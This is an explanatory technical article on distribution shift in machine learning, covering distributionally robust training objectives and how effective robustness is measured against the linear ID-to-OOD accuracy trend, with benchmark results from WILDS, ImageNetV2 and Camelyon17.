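# Effective robustness: does distributionally robust training beat the accuracy that in-distribution performance predicts?

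## What are distribution shift and distributionally robust training?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is used on. Most of the theory of supervised learning (learning to predict a label y from an input x, given examples of both) assumes that training examples and later cases are independent draws from one probability distribution. This assumption often fails in practice, and accuracy usually falls when it does. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of training methods that drops the assumption. DRO aims for a low error on the distribution in a set where the model's error is highest, whereas ordinary training aims for a low average error on the training distribution. The hope is that later data will resemble one of the distributions in the set.

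### Photographs from unfamiliar cameras

Ecologists leave motion-activated cameras in the wild and want a model to name the animal in each photograph. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in real applications, includes a dataset of 203,029 such photographs from 323 cameras. The training set has 129,809 photographs from 243 of the cameras. One test set has 8,154 photographs taken by those same cameras on other days. These are in-distribution (ID) data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data. Another test set has 42,791 photographs from 48 cameras not used in training, and these are out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The task and the list of 182 labels (one of which is "empty") stay the same, but the lighting, camera angle, vegetation and mix of animals differ.

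An ordinarily trained model had a macro F1 of 47.0 on the ID test set and 31.0 on the OOD test set. Macro F1 averages the scores for each species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Plain accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. But on a second pair of ID and OOD sets, which the researchers kept for tuning, the same models' accuracy fell from 82.5% to 62.7%. Part of the reason is that some cameras take far more empty pictures than others, and empty pictures make up about a third of the data. The measured drop therefore depends on the metric and on which unfamiliar cameras are in the test.

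A model might also do worse on new data because the new data are harder, even for a model trained on them. This seems unlikely to explain much of the drop for the cameras, since Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the sets at random. They tested this explanation in another of their datasets, where the task is to spot tumours in tissue slides from an unseen hospital. When they moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so a good part of the loss came from the slides being unlike the training data.

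### What can change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is how labels depend on inputs. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies distribution shifts by which of these two factors changes.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Pedestrians look different in the night images, but their correct label is the same.

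In a subpopulation shift, the data are a mixture of groups whose proportions change, from Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y) to Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y), while the distribution pᵢ within each group stays the same. For example, a hospital might start to see more elderly patients, though elderly patients themselves have not changed.

In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. In the extreme case, someone swaps the labels in a two-class problem, and a model that was always right is now always wrong on the same inputs. No training method can guard against this from the original data alone, because those data contain no evidence of the change.

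How common each kind of shift is depends on the field. Image data mainly have shifts in x, because people mostly agree on what a photograph shows. Tabular data, such as income or health records, leave out variables that affect the label, and when those variables change, so does the relation between the recorded inputs and the label. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes this contrast and adds that, in the tabular case, the original data may reveal little about the new distribution.

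The categories are tidier on paper than in the world. New cameras bring new backgrounds and a new mix of species at once. There is also a logical snag: the usual measure of a change in p(y | x) is ill-defined where training and test inputs do not overlap, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows. (If an input never occurs under the training distribution, there is no old labelling rule for it to depart from.)

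For robust training, it matters more whether the test domains appear in the training data. Koh and colleagues express this distinction by treating all data as a mixture of domains, Σ q_d P_d, where a domain d is a camera, a hospital or a demographic group, P_d is the distribution of data within it, and q_d is its weight. The weights differ between training and test data. If every test domain had some weight in training, the model has trained on data from all of them, though perhaps in unhelpful proportions. If the test domains had zero weight in training, as in the camera example, the model has trained on data from none of them.

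### Two objectives

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and ℓ(θ; x, y) for its loss on an example, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

ERM: minimise over θ the average (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

DRO replaces the average with a worst case:

DRO: minimise over θ the supremum, over all distributions Q in 𝒬, of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

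E_Q is the expected value when examples come from Q, the supremum is the least upper bound (in effect the maximum), and 𝒬 is called the ambiguity set. This approach is much older than deep learning. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

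If 𝒬 contains only the observed training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM. If 𝒬 is larger, DRO guarantees that the model's expected loss on any distribution in 𝒬 is at most the worst-case value that training minimised. The guarantee doesn't cover distributions outside 𝒬, and it bounds loss, not accuracy. ERM could still do better on the distribution in 𝒬 that the model encounters. The value of the guarantee therefore depends mostly on what 𝒬 contains, and there are three common choices.

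### Divergence balls: reweighting the examples

A divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, based on the ratio of their probabilities. A divergence ball is the set of all distributions Q within some radius of the training distribution. In the versions that machine learning mostly uses, Kuhn and colleagues explain, every Q in a ball around a finite training set assigns probability only to the training examples, so Q can only change how much each example counts.

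The simplest version to compute is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction α of the data with the highest loss, where the user picks α. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) defines it for N training examples as the highest weighted average loss when the weights sum to 1 and no weight exceeds 1/(αN).

Suppose a model has losses of 0.1 on six training examples, 1.0 on a seventh and 3.0 on an eighth. The mean, which ERM minimises, is 4.6/8 = 0.575. Now take CVaR at 25%. The cap on each weight is 1/(0.25 × 8) = 1/2, so the worst choice puts half the weight on the loss of 3.0, half on the loss of 1.0, and nothing on the rest. The value is 2.0. The next training step therefore follows the two hard examples and ignores the six easy ones. (Only the next step: once the losses change, a different pair may be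 the worst.)

Other divergences spread the weight more smoothly. Levy and colleagues also treat the χ² divergence, which for weights qᵢ is (1/2N) Σ (N qᵢ − 1)². The half-and-half weighting above has a χ² divergence of 1.5 from equal weights. Among all weightings with a divergence of at most 1.5, the worst case has a loss of about 2.24. It still puts most of its weight on the hard examples, with about 67% on the loss of 3.0, 22% on the loss of 1.0 and a little under 2% on each easy example.

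Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that protecting against a divergence ball is equivalent to controlling the tail of the loss, meaning performance on the hardest inputs. CVaR at level α is the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, and that subpopulation doesn't have to be specified in advance. This protection usually lowers average performance somewhat. In one simulation, they trained linear classifiers on 100 points and then rotated the true boundary between the classes. With no rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss. With a large rotation the order reversed, and the most robust setting did best. Part of that reversal may come from less confident predictions, since their loss function penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, and a less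 confident classifier can have a lower loss without getting more answers right.

Distributionally robust training over a divergence ball has two weaknesses. It gives more weight to hard examples whether they come from a neglected group or are simply mislabelled. More basically, it only reweights the training data, and reweighting photographs from 243 cameras cannot produce a photograph from another camera.

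### Wasserstein balls: moving the examples

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of moving probability to turn one into the other, where c(z, z₀) is the cost of moving an example from z₀ to z. A ball under this distance includes distributions on inputs that nobody has observed. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) builds on this property.

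Solving the problem exactly is intractable for deep networks, so they subtract a penalty instead of fixing a radius. The loss on a training example z₀ becomes

sup over z of { ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) }

where γ sets the price of moving. Training then alternates two moves. The algorithm draws an example and shifts its input uphill on this expression, towards higher loss, until the extra loss no longer pays for the distance. Then it updates the model on the shifted example. Setting the cost of changing a label to infinity keeps the labels fixed. The procedure takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

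DRO is closely related to adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs with small perturbations chosen to mislead it, usually as a defence against attackers. Kuhn and colleagues show that the DRO objective equals the standard adversarial training loss when every example may move by at most a distance r (the ∞-Wasserstein ball). When r instead limits only the average movement, and the loss is convex with bounded slope, the worst-case loss is the ordinary average loss plus r times the steepest slope of the loss. This is ERM with a regularisation penalty, so the distinction between "robust" and "ordinary" training is less sharp than the names suggest.

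Whether a Wasserstein ball covers a realistic shift depends on how distance is measured. Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees for small to moderate perturbations, such as changes to an image that a person would not notice. A photograph from a new camera is far from every training photograph when compared pixel by pixel. A ball wide enough to reach it would also include many images that show nothing recognizable.

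### Mixtures of labelled groups

The last kind of ambiguity set relies on human knowledge of what might go wrong. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) divides the training data into m groups and lets 𝒬 be the set of all mixtures of them, Σ q_g P_g, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The expected loss is linear in the weights, so its maximum is always reached by putting all the weight on one group. Group DRO therefore minimises the highest average loss of any group.

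Their best-known test case is Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but leads to errors on images where the pairing doesn't hold. Bird type and background together give four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images, so a model trained with ERM can do badly on this group with little effect on its average performance.

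Group DRO selects examples by the average loss of their group. In the eight-loss example, suppose the loss of 3.0 and one loss of 0.1 belong to one group, and the other six examples to another. The group averages are 1.55 and 0.25, so group DRO trains on the first group, including its easy example, and ignores the example with a loss of 1.0. A single mislabelled example affects training less in a large group than it does under CVaR. However, someone has to know the right groups and label every training example with its group, though test examples don't need group labels. Group DRO also covers only mixtures of the groups it is given. With one group per camera, it covers any mixture of the 243 training cameras but has no formal guarantee for the other 48.

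That limit applies to DRO in general. Its guarantee covers real OOD data only if the ambiguity set contains a distribution close to theirs. Without that guarantee, robust training might still help by steering the model away from features that fail on hard examples or rare groups, but this has to be tested experimentally.

### More data as the alternative

The main alternative to a new training objective is training on more and broader data. Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before, or instead of, training on the task's own data. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on the task's own data. Zero-shot use means applying a model to a task without training it on any of that task's examples.

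These additions are common. The "ordinary" wildlife model above was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned with ERM on the camera images, so its training data went well beyond the images from the 243 cameras.

A robustly trained model may score higher on OOD data than an ordinary one because of its training objective, or simply because it is a better model overall. In the second case, a larger network or a longer run of ERM might have achieved the same gain. Effective robustness, the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy predicts, is an attempt to separate these explanations and test whether changing the objective improves OOD accuracy in a way that better ordinary training would not.

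## How is effective robustness measured?

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses two image classifiers to show why robustness is awkward to measure. One has an accuracy of 80% on ordinary test data and 75% on shifted data, and the other has 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while the first drops only 5.

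OOD accuracy alone is a poor measure of robustness because it usually rises with ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that higher ID accuracy explains many of the gains that earlier researchers had attributed to robustness.

The drop from ID to OOD accuracy is also a poor measure. A ten-class model that guesses at random is right 10% of the time on any data, so its accuracy doesn't drop even though the model is useless. Effective robustness avoids both problems by comparing a model with ordinary models that have the same ID accuracy.

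### Two scores

Write acc₁(f) for the ID accuracy of a model f and acc₂(f) for its OOD accuracy. Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy to expect from an ordinarily trained model whose ID accuracy is x. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Suppose ordinary models with 80% ID accuracy typically reach about 65% on the shifted data, and those with 90% reach about 77%. Then ρ is about +10 points for the 80% model in the opening example and about −1 point for the 90% model.

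A positive ρ doesn't mean that the shift has stopped mattering. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a large network whose training used 300 million extra images, has a ρ of 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, a test set that researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. The baseline predicts a drop of 8.6 points for a model this accurate, and the actual drop is 7.5. So the network closes about an eighth of the gap. (People do about equally well on both test sets.)

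The other score, relative robustness, compares a model f′ with the model f from which an intervention produced it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Taori and colleagues want an intervention to raise both ρ and τ, because raising ρ alone can leave a model less accurate under the shift. They tested variants of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on short runs of nearly identical video frames, and counted a model as right only if it classified every frame in a run correctly. The adversarially trained variants had an average ρ of +4.3 points but an average τ of −8.5. They were more robust than their ID accuracy would suggest, but on average they classified the videos less accurately than the plain ResNet-50. An intervention with a positive τ and a ρ of zero does improve accuracy under the shift, but a bigger network or more data of the same kind might have produced the same gain.

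τ needs a parent model. A network that someone trained from scratch on different data has no obvious f to subtract, so comparisons of that kind tend to rest on ρ alone.

### Fitting the line

For the fit, Taori and colleagues used 78 ordinary models, trained only on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet training set, with no method aimed at robustness. They measured both accuracies for each model, rescaled them, fitted a straight line to the rescaled values, and converted the line's predictions back into percentages.

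They rescaled with the logit, ln(x/(1 − x)). Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used the probit, Φ⁻¹(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On the probit scale the baseline is

β(x) = Φ(slope · Φ⁻¹(x) + offset)

The predictions used above come from an invented line with a slope of 0.8 and an offset of −0.28, fitted to no real data and applied to probit-transformed accuracies. It predicts 65% accuracy under distribution shift for a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy, and 77% for a model with 90%.

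Rescaling helps because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line through raw accuracies can only hold over a limited range. Both transformations stretch the ends of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors and is a step of 0.75 on the logit scale. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the errors and is a step of only 0.41, although the gain is twice as large in percentage points. The choice has no deep theory behind it, and both teams rescaled because the points then fell much closer to a straight line.

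ρ itself is in percentage points, after the conversion back. This makes values hard to compare at different heights, since a model can gain at most 3 points where the baseline already predicts 97%.

The plot usually shows error bars for both the models and the line. Each model has a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, which accounts for the limited number of test images. Taori and colleagues use 99.5% intervals, and Miller and colleagues use 95%. For the line, Taori and colleagues refitted it to 1,000 random resamples of their models and shaded the band that held 95% of the results. One of the video test sets has only 1,109 images, so a model with 70% accuracy on it has a 99.5% interval of about 4 points either side, and a ρ of 2 points for that model could be due to chance.

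Neither error bar accounts for random variation between training runs. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, compared three runs that differed only in their random seed and had the same ID accuracy of about 82%. Their ratio of OOD to ID accuracy ranged from 0.437 to 0.480. One model above the line is therefore weak evidence that its training method improves effective robustness, even if the test set is large.

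### Gaining effective robustness by guessing

Making a model worse can raise ρ. Miller and colleagues point out that if a classifier on the line randomly replaces some of its answers with blind guesses, it moves above the line.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ten-class model has 95% ID accuracy and 85% OOD accuracy, which puts it on the line with slope 0.8 and offset −0.28. If it ignores the image and guesses at random on half its inputs, its ID accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 10% = 52.5%, and its OOD accuracy falls to 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 10% = 47.5%. The line predicts 40.9% OOD accuracy for a model with 52.5% ID accuracy, so the model has gained 6.6 points of effective robustness even though both its accuracies fell.

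| Share of guesses | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Line's prediction | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 86.5% | 77.5% | 72.7% | +4.8 | −7.5 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 40.9% | +6.6 | −37.5 |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 9.6% | +0.4 | −75.0 |

The rescaling causes this. As the share of guesses grows, the model moves along a straight line on a plot of raw accuracies, from (95%, 85%) to (10%, 10%). The baseline runs between nearly the same two points, but on that plot it curves below the straight line. Most of the gain comes early, and guessing on one input in ten already yields 4.8 points.

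Not every way of weakening a model has this effect. Miller and colleagues found that models trained on less data or for less time are less accurate but stay on the line. But a training method that lowers ID accuracy could have some of the same effect as guessing, and Duchi and Namkoong's simulation showed that robust training can lower average performance. In Taori and colleagues' results, a ResNet-50 trained on images with artificial defocus blur has a ρ of 1.3 points on ImageNetV2, slightly more than EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), but its ordinary ImageNet accuracy is only 31.9%, compared with 76.1% for the plain ResNet-50.

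τ exposes the trick in the table, but only if f and f′ differ in nothing except the intervention. Suppose that the old model had 90% ID accuracy and 77.2% OOD accuracy, and that the new method comes with a bigger network, the 95% model above, plus guessing on one input in twenty. The new model has 90.8% ID accuracy and 81.3% OOD accuracy. Its ρ is +3 points and its τ is +4, so it passes both tests, and yet the guessing did nothing but harm. The bigger network would have scored 85% on the shifted data without it.

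Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers report both ID and OOD accuracy and plot their models alongside others, which at least makes such cases visible. A stricter check for a model with reduced ID accuracy would be to compare its OOD accuracy with that of an ordinary model after replacing enough of the ordinary model's predictions with guesses to match their ID accuracies. If the first model doesn't do better, its height above the line is not evidence of robustness.

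### Choices that move the number

A model's effective robustness, ρ, depends on which models the baseline is fitted to, because those models average about zero by construction. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) uses ImageNet-trained models as the baseline for CLIP, a family of models that learn from images with captions. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues instead fitted one baseline to models trained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 (a set of small images in ten classes) and on mixtures of the two. On one shifted version of CIFAR-10, the models trained only on CIFAR-10 then had an average ρ of −1.65 points, whereas they would have averaged about zero on a line fitted only to them. Shi and colleagues also argue that a single ID test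 set is not enough when training data varies this much, so they predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, using a plane instead of a line.

Shifted test sets often lack some of the original classes. ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, shares only 113 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy on 113 classes isn't comparable to accuracy on 1,000, so Taori and colleagues computed ID accuracy using only ImageNet test images from the shared classes. The overall pattern held when they redrew their plots with accuracy on all 1,000. Ponnock worked with 100 ImageNet classes, of which only 15 occur in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a standard network had misclassified, so ρ measured on those 15 may be a poor guide to ρ on the other 85.

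**Label errors.** If some labels in the shifted set are wrong, even a perfect model appears to drop in accuracy. ρ is less sensitive to these errors than the drop is, because they also lower the baseline. If a tenth of the labels were wrong and no model's prediction matched a wrong label, every OOD accuracy would shrink by a tenth, and a ρ of 4 points would become 3.6. Errors don't cancel this way when one family of models reproduces them more often than another. Taori and colleagues therefore chose test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. ObjectNet was a partial exception, because another researcher had found possible problems with its labels, though a substantial drop remained after allowing for them.

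The least accurate ordinary model in Taori and colleagues' fit is the early network AlexNet, with an ImageNet accuracy of 56.5%. The defocus-blur network's accuracy is 31.9%, about 25 points lower, so its ρ of 1.3 depends on the line staying straight well below the accuracies of the models used to fit it.

Extrapolating upwards is just as risky. On ImageNet-A, whose makers filtered the images with a ResNet-50, models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance. Above that level, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. With a line fitted only to the weaker models, every stronger network would appear to have very large effective robustness, so Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on either side of the bend. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, warn more generally that trends among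 low-accuracy models may not persist at high accuracy unless the training data, loss function and label set are held fixed. They compared models trained on many different datasets, and replaced the linear fit with average OOD accuracy. This avoids extrapolation but brings back the original problem, because the average also rises when a model simply gets better.

### Recent alternatives

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 do without a fitted line. The simplest is to divide OOD accuracy by ID accuracy. Ponnock also calls this ratio "effective robustness", and notes the clash of names. The ratio can disagree badly with ρ. On the invented line above, it rises from 0.82 at an ID accuracy of 80% to 0.89 at 95%, while ρ stays at zero. Ponnock found such a disagreement in small image models that learned to copy a pretrained model's attention maps (the patterns of which parts of an image the network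 relates to each other). Across 15 runs, the ratio rose with the length of training, with a correlation of 0.978, while effective robustness as Taori and colleagues define it tended to fall. Ponnock's main comparisons are between models with nearly equal ID accuracy, where the ratio and ρ rank models the same way, and the ratio is best used only in such cases.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (2025) uses two measures together, each computed over 40 models. The first is the average change in the sum of ID and OOD accuracy, and the second is how far the models move towards the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. In the example above, guessing half the time would halve the distance to the diagonal by cutting the gap between the accuracies from 10 points to 5, so the second measure can be improved as easily as ρ by making a model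 worse. The first measure would show a loss of 80 points.

Larger models had smaller accuracy drops on *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image shifts that gradually increase in severity. To test whether model size itself explained this, the researchers computed the partial correlation between model size and OOD accuracy, which is the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of ID accuracy. They concluded that higher ID accuracy explained the improvement and the extra parameters did not. This method can find patterns across a collection of models, but it doesn't give each model a score, and it still assumes a linear relation.

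Forecasting models are scored by error rather than accuracy. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) reports three numbers: the error on clean data, the error under the worst of eight simulated sensor faults, and the worst degradation from clean to faulty data. It judges a robustness method by how much it changes each number compared with a baseline model of the same architecture. Degradation alone would be misleading, because a model that ignored its sensors and always made the same forecast would show none, even if its error on clean data were high.

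None of these numbers shows why the shifted data are hard. When data change over the years, accuracy may fall because the model has failed to adapt or because the task has become harder for any model. ρ can't separate these explanations, because the baseline models also learned from the old data and their accuracy falls in either case. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) proposes three metrics to separate them.

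Finally, acc₂ is an average over the whole shifted test set, so a ρ near zero is compatible with a large loss on part of it. A model that gains 5 points on four fifths of the images and loses 20 on the remaining fifth has the same OOD accuracy as before, and the same ρ if its ID accuracy hasn't changed. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches a shifted test set for subsets where the usual trend breaks down. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of the data in a new setting. Because the search is designed to find failures, this range doesn't show how often a user would meet one.

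## How regular is the linear trend, and where does it fail?

The first evidence for the linear trend came from a check for overfitting. For almost ten years, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets and had often tuned their models on those images, so part of the apparent progress might not have carried over to new photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs et al., 2019) tested this by repeating the steps that had produced the two test sets to create new ones.

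ImageNetV2, the new test set for ImageNet, has 10,000 photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr, uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. Paid crowd workers picked out the ones that showed the right object. CIFAR-10.1, the new test set for CIFAR-10, has about 2,000 images from the same large collection of tiny images as the original. Two of the researchers labelled them, a task that paid students had done for CIFAR-10.

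Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet, which is far more than chance would produce in test sets of this size. But the order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet network went from 82.9% to 72.2%, AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%, and Fisher vectors, a method from before deep learning, from 35.1% to 24.1%. Straight lines summarised the results well:

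CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so gains on the old test set came with larger gains on the new one. If researchers had fitted later models more closely to the old test images, the gains would have shrunk on the new set. Overfitting that caused the same drop in every model would leave the slope unchanged, and Recht and colleagues accept that they can't exclude it. They think it more likely that the new images are slightly harder. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) had already found drops of 4 to 10 points on CIFAR-10 alone, with smaller drops for newer and more accurate models.

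The size of the drop depended on how Recht and colleagues chose the photographs. They recorded the share of crowd workers who had selected each one, and built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool. When the shares matched those of the original ImageNet images, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average. When they required a share of at least 70%, it fell by 3.2 points. When they used the ten most-selected photographs in each class, it rose by 2.1 points. The models lay close to a line in all three cases, but the height of the line changed.

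The trend is closer to linear on the probit scale. On raw accuracies, the ImageNet formula predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors, which is more than 5 points too low. A probit line drawn through only two models, the top network and Fisher vectors, predicts 43.1% for AlexNet, within a point of its actual 44.0%.

### Other shifts and other models

Researchers usually report how well a line fits as R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit. Taori and colleagues fitted lines to the 78 ordinary ImageNet models in their baseline and found an R² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of single video frames. They suggest that the 0.83 is lower because the categories in that set match ImageNet's poorly and because it has only 2,530 images. But the other video set has only 1,109 images, so the poor category match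 seems the more likely cause.

R² also depends on how much the models' OOD accuracies vary. Suppose the models typically miss the line by 1 point. If their OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is 1 − 1²/10² = 0.99. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the same misses give 1 − 1²/2² = 0.75. Even when R² is high over a wide range of models, deviations from the line can therefore be large enough to matter to someone choosing between two good models.

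These results concerned ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and close relatives, and Miller and colleagues tested how far the pattern extends beyond them. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations, counting models saved partway through training. Besides many kinds of neural network, they included nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression, all working directly on pixels. For each shift, they plotted ID against OOD accuracy on the probit scale and fitted a line.

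| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (remade test set) | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (remade again, with other annotators) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (images from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (images from ImageNet) | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
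| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Computer-rendered objects | New background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

In the satellite task, models classify land or buildings by use into 62 categories. The training images date from 2002 to 2013, and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018. Miller and colleagues scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst, usually Africa. Group DRO tries to improve this kind of worst-group accuracy, but for ordinary models, average ID accuracy already predicted it closely.

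The wildlife result is harder to interpret because its score is macro F1, an average over species, many of which have ten or fewer test images. Pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so the two groups have separate rows. When Miller and colleagues plotted the models trained without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the error bars of all but one reached the line for their group. The R² of 0.536 may therefore reflect noisy measurement more than real differences in robustness.

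### What moves a model along the line

Miller and colleagues next varied how they trained three kinds of CIFAR-10 model: a linear classifier on pixels, a classifier on random image features, and a ResNet. They used ResNets with 18 to 101 layers and learning rates from 0.00001 to 10, and tested them after each of 350 passes through the data. They also trained all three kinds of model on subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images.

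These changes often had a large effect on accuracy, but the models stayed on the line fitted to the full collection, with an R² of 0.99 for each kind of change. A deep network partway through training had about the same OOD accuracy as a fully trained simpler model with the same ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern on other shifts, including fog and the satellite images.

So the usual ways of improving a classifier raise OOD accuracy by the amount the line predicts, and produce no effective robustness. The one exception in the wildlife data was that pretrained models fine-tuned with weight decay lay above the line of those fine-tuned without it. However, the models with the highest in-distribution and OOD scores used no weight decay.

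In 2026, Ponnock directly altered the attention patterns of small image transformers. The largest alteration covered half the difference in attention patterns between the two training methods being compared. Among models with equal in-distribution accuracy, effective robustness did not change with the alterations.

### Where the line breaks

The linear trend fails most clearly on Camelyon17, a dataset where models must detect tumours in tissue from a hospital not seen in training. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. Miller and colleagues tried several ways to make the trend more regular.

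| Camelyon17 models | R² |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, single runs | 0.40 |
| Averaged over ten random seeds | 0.39 |
| Averaged, with training stopped early using ID data | 0.77 |
| Averaged, with training stopped early using separate OOD data | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, single runs | 0.05 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, averaged | 0.14 |
| Trained with artificial colour changes, single runs | 0.77 |
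| Trained with artificial colour changes, averaged | 0.95 |

Averaging over seeds barely changed the first result, so random variation between runs doesn't explain most of the scatter. The colour changes, which imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue, helped a great deal. But they also left every model with high ID accuracy, so the 0.95 is not evidence about weaker models.

One possible cause is that the test images are too alike. The 85,054 tissue patches in the OOD set come from only ten slides at one hospital, so a model that handles that hospital's stain badly can misclassify thousands of patches at once. To test whether this could weaken a linear trend, Miller and colleagues built test sets of 10,000 aeroplane and cat images from altered copies of a few CIFAR images. R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of distinct images increased. Repetition in the training set mattered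 much less, and R² was still 0.89 when that set had only two distinct images per class. The simulation makes the explanation plausible for Camelyon17 but doesn't establish it.

Effective robustness loses most of its meaning when the fitted line predicts individual models poorly. A robustly trained model could then score 20 points above the line and still do no better than some ordinary models.

The linear trend failed on an early version of the wildlife benchmark for a different reason. That version assigned photographs from the training cameras at random to the training set or the ID test set. These cameras shoot in bursts, so the ID test set contained near-copies of training photographs. This made the ID test so easy that fine-tuned models all scored well on it, while their OOD scores varied widely, and the plot was close to a vertical line. The later version splits the photographs by date,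 and the trend is much clearer. Some training settings also differed, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split is the main cause.

Something similar may have happened with text. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) compares DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, with a linear classifier at detecting fake news. DistilBERT's ID score was nearly perfect. On unfamiliar topics, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on real and fake articles) was 61%, compared with 95% for the linear classifier. But DistilBERT did slightly better than the linear classifier on articles from a different period, so no single ID score can predict both results.

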